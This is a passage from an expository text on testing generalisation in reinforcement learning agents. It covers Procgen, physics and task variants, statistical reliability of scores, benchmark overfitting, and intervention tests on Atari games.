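One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning algorithms. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) therefore extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In every game, the agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions. The generator controls the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. The designers believe that more than 99% of levels can be solved, though the generator doesn't guarantee that all can.

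The suite has two standard settings for testing generalisation:

| Setting | Training levels per game | Training steps | Computing time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 hours |
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 hours |

In both settings, the test levels come from each game's full distribution of levels, which is so large that a test level is very unlikely to have appeared in training. As with Atari, researchers normally train a separate network for each game, so a good average over the 16 games is not evidence of transfer between games.

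Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and new ones. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the standard test because agents were just beginning to generalise at around that number. In some games the gap was small only because the agent also did badly in training. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small DQN-style network hardly learned at all.

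Another Procgen experiment imitates the way agents train on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved through a fixed sequence until it failed. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games, they became competent over the first several levels and seemed to be making real progress. A test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. The result shows that a rising score can be very misleading when every episode starts in the same place, but it doesn't prove that Atari agents are equally brittle, since Atari games differ from Procgen games in many ways.

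Which training levels an agent practises on also matters. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested a method that replays the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most. Compared with choosing levels at random, this significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with a form of data augmentation.

### A competition with hidden games

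Researchers can tune their algorithms to Procgen's public games, as some did with Atari, so the organisers of a 2020 competition created four new games (caterpillar, gemjourney, hovercraft and safezone) and hid them from entrants. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure and results. Entrants submitted training code, not trained networks. In the final, the organisers ran each entry's code on the 16 public games and the four hidden ones, with 200 levels and 8 million steps of training per game. They then tested each resulting network on 1,000 random levels.

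In the contest that limited training to 200 levels, the winning entry averaged 0.61 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and the organisers' PPO baseline averaged 0.20. In a parallel contest with unlimited training levels, the same winner scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37, which gives a rough idea of how much the limit lowered scores.

The hidden games tested whether a learning procedure worked on games its designers hadn't tuned it for. They did not test transfer between games, because the organisers trained a new network on each hidden game first. The final score averaged all 20 games, so the four hidden ones counted for only a fifth of it.

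The results suggest that the remedies that worked in CoinRun may not always help. The runner-up, which scored 0.53, used ordinary PPO with a weight penalty and careful tuning, and its developers found that data augmentation, batch normalisation and dropout did not help. The winning team did use augmentation, mainly random shifts of the image.

### Choosing which contexts to hold out

Kirk and colleagues point out that if the seed is the only setting a tester can change, the main choice is how many levels to train on: one, a limited set, or all but a few held-out seeds. They think holding out some seeds should be the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning, although this tests generalisation only weakly when the agent has trained on practically all the levels.

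Much more is possible when the tester controls meaningful parameters. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. Picture a square grid in which friction increases from left to right and gravity from bottom to top, each running from 0.5 to 1. In one set of training environments, gravity stays at 1 while friction varies, which covers the top edge of the square. In the rest, friction stays at 1 while gravity varies, which covers the right edge. The tester can then choose among four kinds of test:

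- **Same distribution.** The tester draws new points from the top and right edges in the same way as for training.
- **Interpolation.** The tester picks particular values within a training range, such as friction of 0.7 with gravity of 1. To make this more demanding, the training set could leave out friction between 0.65 and 0.75.
- **New combinations of familiar values.** Friction and gravity are both 0.5, at the bottom left corner. The agent has met each value, but never the two together.
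- **Extrapolation.** Friction is 0.2, to the left of the square and outside anything the agent has experienced.

The agent has had no opportunity to learn what happens when both parameters are low, because the training environments left out the bottom left corner of the square. If they had filled the whole square, testing there would have been ordinary interpolation. A claim that an agent can handle "friction from 0.5 to 1 and gravity from 0.5 to 1" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester also says which pairs of values occurred in training.

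Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered scale, such as friction, to be easiest. They expect new combinations involving unordered options, such as colour schemes, to be harder, followed by extrapolation along an ordered scale. Entirely new options, such as an unfamiliar type of object, should be hardest. This order is only a rough guide, because the size of the change also matters. In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent trained on mazes of up to 13 by 13 cells found more than 90% of the targets in larger mazes. That agent had a map of each maze and a network designed to use it, so the result shows what an agent can do with suitable built-in structure.

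Test levels can also come from a different source than the training levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tests agents on hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Agents trained with ACCEL, a method that edits levels to keep them challenging, always solved the first level, solved the fourth in 30% of attempts and never solved the fifteenth. Agents trained on purely random levels solved none of the twelve levels in the same table. Hand-designed levels are a useful check on the generator, since an agent may do well on generated levels by relying on regularities that a human designer would not reproduce. But a score of zero is hard to interpret without the training score, because the agent may not have learned the game at all.

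### Changing the physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared interpolation with extrapolation in six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task had three versions. The default version fixed the physical parameters. The random version drew them for each episode from ranges around the defaults, and the extreme version drew them from outside those ranges. For the hopping robot, friction was 0.8 by default, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

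They measured success by a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, because the reward itself can change with the physics. A heavier robot uses more energy, for example, and so earns less reward for the same walk. From the success rates they calculated three numbers:

- Default performance is the success rate when training and testing both use the default version.
- Interpolation is the success rate when both use the random version.
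- Extrapolation combines three tests: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. It is the geometric mean of their success rates, meaning the cube root of their product.

The geometric mean penalises uneven results. Success rates of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

The table gives percentages averaged over the six tasks. A2C and PPO are standard algorithms. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² uses a network with memory to adapt to the current physics.

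| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. This is a fair summary of all the combinations they tried, since EPOpt mostly failed to learn when paired with A2C. But EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in every column of their table because of its results in the three tasks with continuous actions.

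The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the pole-balancing task, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation. With the hopping robot, PPO fell from 86% in the default version to 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation. A single figure for "robustness to physics" would be of little use for judging performance on either task.

### Finding the cause of a failure

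Suppose a CoinRun agent succeeds on seed 12 and dies on seed 731. The second level has a different background, wider gaps and more enemies. The seed changes all of these at once, so any of them could have caused the failure. Running thousands more seeds would give a more precise failure rate but would not identify the cause unless someone labelled the levels' features.

Kirk and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of suites like Procgen, and *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) makes the same criticism. The CARL suite addresses it by letting the tester set the relevant parameters directly. The tester could then widen the gaps step by step, keeping the rest of the level fixed, to see where the agent begins to fail. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated and controlled features. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets the tester control their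 appearance. In MiniHack, the tester can specify parts of a level in a description language and let the generator fill in the rest.

Adjustable parameters help only if the tester varies them separately. The extreme version in Packer and colleagues' study moves every parameter outside its training range at once, so a tester can't tell whether friction, body density or motor power caused the hopping robot's failures there. A suite also lets testers vary only the parameters its designers thought of, whereas a generator with many random choices may produce a troublesome combination nobody anticipated. It makes sense to use random seeds to estimate how often an agent fails and controlled changes to investigate why.

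### Unfamiliar buildings

Newer suites separate the kinds of change more explicitly. In *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to control heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a detailed energy simulator. The suite contains 6,000 generated buildings of six types, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Separate tests change the goal (such as the target temperature), the building's physics, the available controls, or the type of building.

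In one experiment, researchers tested temperature-control agents on 100 unseen houses. A general agent had trained on many other houses, and a second agent had also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. For comparison, the researchers trained a specialist on each of the 100 test houses. The specialists did best by a wide margin, followed by the agent with the extra facts. The specialists were also consistent across houses. The other two agents generally kept the temperature near the target but failed badly in a few houses, and an average would have obscured those failures.

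This comparison is more informative than an ordinary generalisation gap because the specialists would also score poorly if the test houses happened to be hard to heat. Their results therefore indicate how much of a poor score is due to the house and how much is due to its unfamiliarity.

Taboga and colleagues trained a single policy on four building types with different sensors and controls. In tests on 20 unseen buildings, the policy outperformed a conventional controller in some cases. The suite also defines stricter tests, such as training in retail stores and testing in warehouses.

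### Unfamiliar instructions

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) varies the task itself. Each task is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. A formula might require an agent to avoid region A until it reaches region B, and then to visit region C. The suite has 19 variants, including some with simulated vehicles, a walking robot and a robot arm. The regions have new random positions in each episode, in both training and testing.

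Guo and colleagues compared five methods on familiar kinds of formula and on more complex, unseen ones. The table lists the success rates in LetterWorld, a simple grid environment. The last column is a rough calculation explained below.

| Method | Familiar formulas | Unseen formulas | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 35% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 69% |
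| RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 83% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 96% |

LTL2Action gives its policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula, and a new formula can produce an encoding unlike any in training. GenZ-LTL gives its policy only the current subgoal, so the policy handles a long, unfamiliar formula as a series of short, familiar tasks. This is probably why GenZ-LTL's performance dropped so little.

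However, the unseen formulas were also longer. Successful episodes took nearly three times as many steps for LTL2Action and about twice as many for the other four methods. If a task twice as long is like two familiar tasks in a row, with an independent chance of success in each, the expected success rate is the square of the rate on familiar tasks. For DeepLTL, this is 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, almost exactly the observed rate. Length alone could account for most or all of the decline in the other four methods, but not for LTL2Action's fall to 1%. The calculation is crude, but other results from Guo and colleagues also suggest that length lowers success rates. When they increased the number of targets an agent had to visit in sequence from 2 to 10, success rates fell steadily for LTL2Action, DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings.

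## How many runs and test levels does a reliable result need?

A success rate on unseen levels is an estimate that would change if the researcher retrained the agent, drew other test levels, or replayed the same ones. Evaluating a single trained policy requires many test levels, often hundreds. To support a claim about the learning algorithm, researchers also need to repeat the training, and they have usually done too few runs.

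### Three sources of chance

Every training run starts from a training seed, a random number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during learning. This is separate from the seed of a level. The same algorithm with a new training seed produces a different policy. The score also depends on which test levels are sampled, because some are easier than others. Even on a single level, the same policy can succeed once and fail another time, since the environment or the policy's choice of actions may be random.

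This last kind of variation can be surprisingly large. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robot-arm policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and, six days later, in 2 of 10. (The policy had learned by imitating demonstrations, but a policy trained on rewards poses the same problem.)

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured all three sources in a small grid world where an agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The experiment trained two kinds of network 30 times each, one with memory and one without, and tested every policy on the same 64 unseen maps. The variance of an average success rate is

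V = S/n + I/(nm) + E/(nmk) + L/m

Here n is the number of training runs, m the number of maps, and k the number of episodes per map. S is the variance between training runs, L the variance between maps, and E the variance between replays of one map by one policy. I is the variance that arises because particular runs struggle on particular maps. For the network without memory, the estimates were S = 0.0032, L = 0.0911, E = 0.1313 and I = 0.0184. The term L/m applies only to claims about new maps, and it cancels when agents are compared on the same maps.

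Putting these values into the formula gives the following standard errors, which are the typical sizes of the chance error, in percentage points:

| Design | Result for these maps only | Result for new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs, 64 maps, 1 episode each | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 60 runs, 64 maps, 1 episode each | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 30 runs, 128 maps, 1 episode each | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 30 runs, 64 maps, 3 episodes each | 1.2 | 4.0 |

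Doubling the number of training runs hardly improves the estimate for new maps, because all the policies are still tested on the same 64 maps. If a generator can supply unlimited levels, a tester with time for 1,000 episodes should therefore run one episode on each of 1,000 levels rather than ten on each of 100.

Replaying saved policies matters more when the result is a yes-or-no verdict. Reveron-Fonseca counted a run as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. Replays reversed this verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with memory.

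The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher hopes to detect, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the number. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the two kinds of network would require 3 runs of each if the difference was 20 points, 11 if it was 10 points, and 43 if it was 5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to further training pretrained models with reinforcement learning, gives a similar calculation for runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

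A pilot experiment can provide the variances for such a calculation. For *CRAX*, a suite of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they chose to use ten.

### The re-analysis of Atari 100k

Atari experiments usually have few runs because they require so much computing. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were typical, and that five or fewer had been common since DQN. Five runs on each of more than 50 games took over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

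"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" measured how much a reported score can vary when it is based on only a few runs. The study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. It trained several published algorithms 100 times on every game and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes. It then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the score that a researcher with only those runs would have reported.

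Researchers usually reported the median human-normalised score across games, which varied a great deal from one small set of runs to another. With five runs, the 95% interval for the advantage of the SPR algorithm over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs per game.

Some published rankings changed in the larger experiment. OTR had a higher reported score than DER, but the experiment suggested that DER may be better. DER also appeared to be better than CURL, although CURL's published score was higher. That reversal arose mainly because the scoring procedures differed. CURL's developers had reported the best of ten evaluations during training, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

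They also examined Procgen results from ten runs per game. For each pair of algorithms, they estimated the chance that a run of one would beat a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. Several algorithms whose developers had claimed an improvement had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method. For one pair, the chance was between 40% and 50%.

### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing an interval with every overall score. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, estimates how much the score would vary if someone repeated the training runs:

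1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so that one run may appear twice and another not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose three runs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in one game and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 in another. The average over both games is 0.85. One draw might give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for the first game and 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 for the second, with an average of 0.95. "Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately within each game, so both games are always present.

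The bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals for overall scores on Atari 100k were about right with ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 classic environments some 334,000 times each, and concluded in *Position* that bootstrap intervals are untrustworthy with fewer than 100 runs. They used a stricter standard, which required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. They doubt that most researchers have the resources to rank algorithms reliably, and recommend putting more effort into controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

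These intervals treat the games as fixed, which is a more serious limitation for claims of generality. A narrow interval means that new training runs on the same games would probably give a similar score. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to estimate how the score would change with a different set, and the intervals became much wider.

The same reasoning applies to test levels. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first resamples the training runs and then the test items within each run, because all the items in one run depend on the same trained network. Treating 3 networks tested on 100 levels as 300 independent results would give far too narrow an interval for the training method. (That paper had only three runs per method, and acknowledges that its own intervals are approximate.)

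### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose an agent's normalised scores in eight games are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 12.0. Three common summaries give quite different impressions:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.4 / 8 | 2.05 |
| Median | (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 | 0.65 |
| Interquartile mean | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 | 0.675 |

The mean makes the agent look twice as good as the reference human, although the agent scored lower than the human in six of the eight games. The median depends only on the middle two scores, so the three lowest could all fall to zero without changing it.

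The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. In the example, this removes 0.1, 0.4, 1.2 and 12.0. Agarwal and colleagues pool the scores of all runs in all games before discarding any. They recommend the interquartile mean because one extraordinary game can't dominate it, and because it varies much less than the median when there are few runs.

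But the interquartile mean discards the environments where the agent did worst, and those matter most to a claim that the agent can handle every environment in a family. If the scores of 0.1 and 0.4 both fell to zero, the interquartile mean would still be 0.675. On Atari 100k, an agent could score zero in every run of six games and none of those zeros would count, because six games make up only 23% of the runs and the interquartile mean discards the lowest 25%.

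In *SUN* (2026), one version of the exploration method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because some of its training runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes. *SUN* defends the interquartile mean as a measure of typical performance, which is reasonable if that is what a researcher wants to measure. Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers who want algorithms that work reliably on every problem should use a measure that includes the lowest scores.

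The interquartile mean has nevertheless become common even in robustness studies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it, with stratified bootstrap intervals, to summarise results on modified Atari games.

Agarwal and colleagues offer two measures that put more weight on failure. One is the mean of the lowest quarter of the scores, which is 0.25 in the example. The other, the optimality gap, is the average shortfall below a target such as the human score. With a target of 1, the shortfalls in the example are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the gap is 0.35.

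A performance profile avoids choosing a single summary. It's a graph of the fraction of runs that score above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (total number of runs)

The profile for the eight scores plots the fraction of scores above each threshold τ. It is 7/8 at τ = 0.2, 5/8 at 0.5, 2/8 at 1 and 1/8 at 2. It stays at 1/8 until τ reaches 12, which makes the outlier obvious, and the early drop shows the weak games. If no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean.

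Two agents' profiles often cross, which means neither agent is better at every threshold. Among agents trained on the full Atari suite, for example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. A profile also doesn't show which games produced the low scores, so a claim of generality needs a table of results by game as well.

### How many test levels

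For a single policy tested once on each of n randomly drawn levels, the standard error of the success rate p is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a policy solves 90 of 100 levels, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Halving the standard error would take 400 levels. If another policy solves 84 out of a different 100 levels, the standard error of the six-point difference is 4.7 points, so the result is only weak evidence that the first policy is better. Testing both policies on the same levels usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard level then counts against both.

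This formula doesn't work when the policy never fails, because it would give an error of zero. Suppose a policy solves all 300 test levels. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of doing this. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of levels, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 levels without a failure.

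The bound holds only if the levels are drawn independently from one generator, so playing each of 30 levels ten times would not count as 300 draws. It also does not apply to levels from another generator, where the failure rate could be 50%.

The bound also does not apply to the next policy that the same algorithm produces. A bound for that would require counting training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an example in which all 50 training runs reach a certain stage of the task. The 95% interval for the chance that a new run will do so is 92.9% to 100%, so a 7% chance of failure is still compatible with that result.

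### Overfitting to the benchmark

All these calculations assume that the test results did not influence the choice of agent. Suppose a researcher has 20 policies, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on its own sample of 100 levels. The best will score about 95% on average. Reporting that score would exaggerate the policy's ability by about five points, even though no policy trained on a test level.

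The same thing happens when a researcher saves the policy at intervals during training and reports the saved version, or checkpoint, with the best test score. Choosing among checkpoints is reasonable in itself, because policies often get worse as training continues. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks. In about two-thirds of comparisons, choosing the checkpoint that did best in separate validation episodes gave a better policy than keeping the last one. They measured the quality of the policies from a different set of starting states, so lucky validation episodes couldn't inflate the result. A test of generalisation therefore needs three sets of levels: one for training, one for choosing the checkpoint and settings, and one for the final score.

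Designers can also overfit a benchmark through the learning algorithm. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues use the term "environment overfitting" for an algorithm so customised to the evaluation environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. In the extreme case, a designer could build the known best policy for a familiar benchmark into an "algorithm" that learns nothing and still beats every real learner. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable because a designer with a simulator can try unlimited variations before the official test.

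They accept specialisation that suits an agent's purpose, such as tuning a helicopter controller to the winds it will actually meet. The controller is overfitted if its designer tuned it to the winds in the test and it fails in the winds it was meant for.

Tuning can determine which algorithm wins a published comparison. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recounts that the developers of SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but other researchers later tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Settings tuned on one environment may also fail on another. In *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which uses small games based on Agar.io, PPO often collapsed when researchers tuned it on one game and ran it on another.

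Selection also happens more slowly, over the years that researchers share a suite. They keep and build on the methods that scored well on it, so later methods inherit many choices that suit its games.

### Hidden tests and choices made in advance

Whiteson and colleagues propose two ways to test on a family of environments. In the open version, the designer knows the family and can practise on any number of samples from it, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test. In the secret version, the designer sees only a fixed set of examples and has to guess what else the family contains. The secret version protects against tuning to the family itself, but it needs a trusted outsider to run the test. It suits competitions, such as the Procgen contest with four hidden games, better than comparisons made over many years, because the family would have to stay secret throughout.

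One study tried 3,024 settings for each of three types of agent on 25 environments, then tested the best setting of each type on 100 new ones. The environments differed in the range of values the agent could observe. An agent that adjusted to the range it encountered did about as well as one that received the correct range in advance. A test in a single environment couldn't have shown the value of adjusting, because the designer could have looked up the range.

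A researcher working alone can get some of the same protection by fixing the analysis before seeing the results. Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory beat the one without by 25 points and did better with 29 of 30 training seeds. The task may have required memory, but a network with memory can also count steps, which is useful when an episode has a time limit. The follow-up experiment therefore compared the network with memory to a memory-free network of the same size that received the current time step as an input. In the written plan, Reveron-Fonseca required a lead of at least 15 points to support the memory explanation and set aside 64 new maps, sealed until the analysis was final.

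On those maps, the lead was 3.3 points. It was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests), so without the threshold it could have been mistaken for confirmation. The original 25-point lead was repeatable, but most of it came from knowing the time. Thirty training runs had measured the size of that lead precisely but hadn't shown what caused it.

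## Does the agent still succeed when one feature of a familiar game is changed?

Agents often fail when one feature of a familiar game is changed. Some with excellent Atari scores have lost most of their points after a tester moved some shields by three pixels, repainted a boxer or stopped the traffic on a road. In this kind of test, called an intervention, the tester changes one feature of the environment, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the agent still succeeds. The test can show that a particular change caused a failure, but working out why that change mattered is harder and takes several comparisons.

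### An agent that follows its opponent

In Pong, the agent and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. The opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle and the ball are usually at similar heights. An agent could therefore learn to position its own paddle by tracking either one. Both policies would score well in the ordinary game, but tracking the opponent's paddle would be a shortcut, because the task depends on the ball.

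*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by making the opponent stand still after it returned the ball. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the tool edits the console's memory while the game runs. Finding the right memory cell takes some investigation. Pong stores the opponent's height in two cells, but changing only one of them moves the paddle, because the game overwrites the other at the next step. At each step, the tool compares the ball's current and previous positions to check whether it is heading for the agent. If it is, the tool puts the opponent back at the height where it hit the ball.

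The table gives average scores. The agents trained with PPO for 10 million frames, with three runs of each kind. The people had practised only on the original game.

| Player | Original game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Agent trained on the variant | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The agent trained on the original went from winning comfortably to losing heavily, although an opponent that stops moving should be easier to beat.

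### What each comparison rules out

The score in the unchanged game confirms that the agent had learned to play. The comparison agent was trained on the variant, so its 18.1 points are not evidence of generalisation, but they do show that the edit didn't break the game or make it too hard for this algorithm and network. The people's scores help check whether the variant demands a skill that the original didn't, and in Pong they barely changed. Random play provides a floor and can also reveal that an edit has changed the scoring. The failing agent still scored several points above that floor, so it had kept some ability.

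Leaving out one of these comparisons can lead to the wrong conclusion. In Kangaroo, the player steers a mother kangaroo up to her baby while monkeys attack. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200 and the agent's fell from 1,838 to 0. An agent trained on the safe version also scored 0, so the algorithm couldn't learn this version at all in the time allowed, and the original agent's drop isn't good evidence of a failure to generalise. The original agent had probably earned most of its points by punching monkeys, and without them it had to make the whole climb with little reward on the way.

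Boxing shows why it is useful to test people as well as agents. When one of the boxer's arms was disabled, the agent's score fell from 90.9 to 1.9. An agent trained with one arm scored 82.2, so the variant was learnable. But people's scores also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8, which suggests that anyone would need to relearn some of the game after losing an arm.

### Positions an Amidar agent could never have met

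An earlier experiment had shown how small a damaging change can be. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid. Each line segment earns points the first time the player covers it, and contact with any of five enemies ends the episode. They wrote their own version of the game, which let them set up any position they liked, and divided the possible states into three kinds:

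- **On-policy states** are the ones the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are ones that some other policy could reach from that start, but this agent doesn't.
- **Unreachable states** are legal positions that no policy can reach from that start, such as a board with one segment already filled in before the first move.

Success in an off-policy state, such as a position from the middle of a person's game, is hard to interpret because the agent may have visited that state while exploring during training. An unreachable state is certain to be new to the agent, even if the tester has no record of the training. Off-policy states also tend to differ from familiar ones in several ways at once, whereas a tester with a simulator can change a single feature of a familiar state.

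In one demonstration, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent closer to completing the level. The main experiment used five kinds of change, all made before play began: filling one to four segments, adding a new segment, removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, and starting the player somewhere else. Filled segments and new starting places hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment.

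The agent was a relative of DQN, which chooses the action with the highest predicted future reward. The researchers could therefore compare its predictions with what happened next:

value error(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

Here v̂(s) is the return the network predicts from state s, and v_π(s) is the return the agent actually collects from that state onward. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the predictions were always too high, so anyone monitoring them for a warning would have been falsely reassured.

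For comparison, Witty and colleagues trained an agent on each kind of altered game. The agent trained with an added segment collected 94% as much reward as the original agent did in the ordinary game. The figures were 90% with a new starting place, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a displaced enemy. With enemies removed, the figure was only 14%, so a poor score in that condition would be weak evidence about transfer.

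They also tried to train less brittle agents. The most effective method was to begin every training episode with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the reward in all the altered games, and when an enemy was displaced, the agent did almost as well as one trained in that condition. Training until the score stopped improving made generalisation slightly worse. Much of the brittleness may therefore have come from training on a deterministic game that always started the same way. Agents trained with sticky actions should have less of this problem.

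### Modes built into the games

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) changed the games using the modes and difficulty settings that came with the original cartridges. The games' makers added these to entertain people, so using them protects against a biased test in the same way as using the games themselves.

The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default setting of each of four games, then tested it on other settings without further training. For comparison, they trained new networks for 50 million frames on each of those settings. The table gives average scores over five runs.

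| Game and mode | What changes | Agent trained on the default | Agent trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | The aliens are hard to see until hit | 179 | 518 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | More and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
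| Breakout, mode 12 | The bricks are invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Hero, mode 1 | Play starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |

In the first row, the transferred Space Invaders agent scored only about a third as much as an agent trained with moving shields. The new mode wasn't harder for DQN, which averaged 699 when trained and tested with fixed shields and did at least as well when trained and tested with moving ones. Freeway's mode 4 uses exactly the same images as the default, and a policy of going up while avoiding cars ought to work in both, but the transferred agent scored only about half as much as an agent trained in mode 4.

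In Freeway's mode 1, always repeating the single best action scored 5.0, more than the transferred agent scored. But the cause of the agent's failure is unclear, because DQN barely learned this mode even when it trained there, and the mode changes several features at once. Hero's mode 1 is just a later, harder part of the game.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the Freeway agent saved every 500,000 frames. In mode 1, the transferred score rose at first and then fell as training on the default game continued, which is the classic pattern of overfitting. Training with dropout and a penalty on large weights, two of the remedies from the CoinRun experiments, raised the transferred score from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields and from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway's mode 4. In Breakout, they lowered it from 43.4 to 31.0. In most settings, training a new agent from scratch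 still gave a better result.

### Easier versions of 17 games

A fall in score on a harder variant may show only that the agent's skill is limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore focuses on variants that should be no harder for a person than the original game. At the time of the study, in 2025, HackAtari offered more than 224 variants of 33 games. The researchers tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games, with 30 episodes on each.

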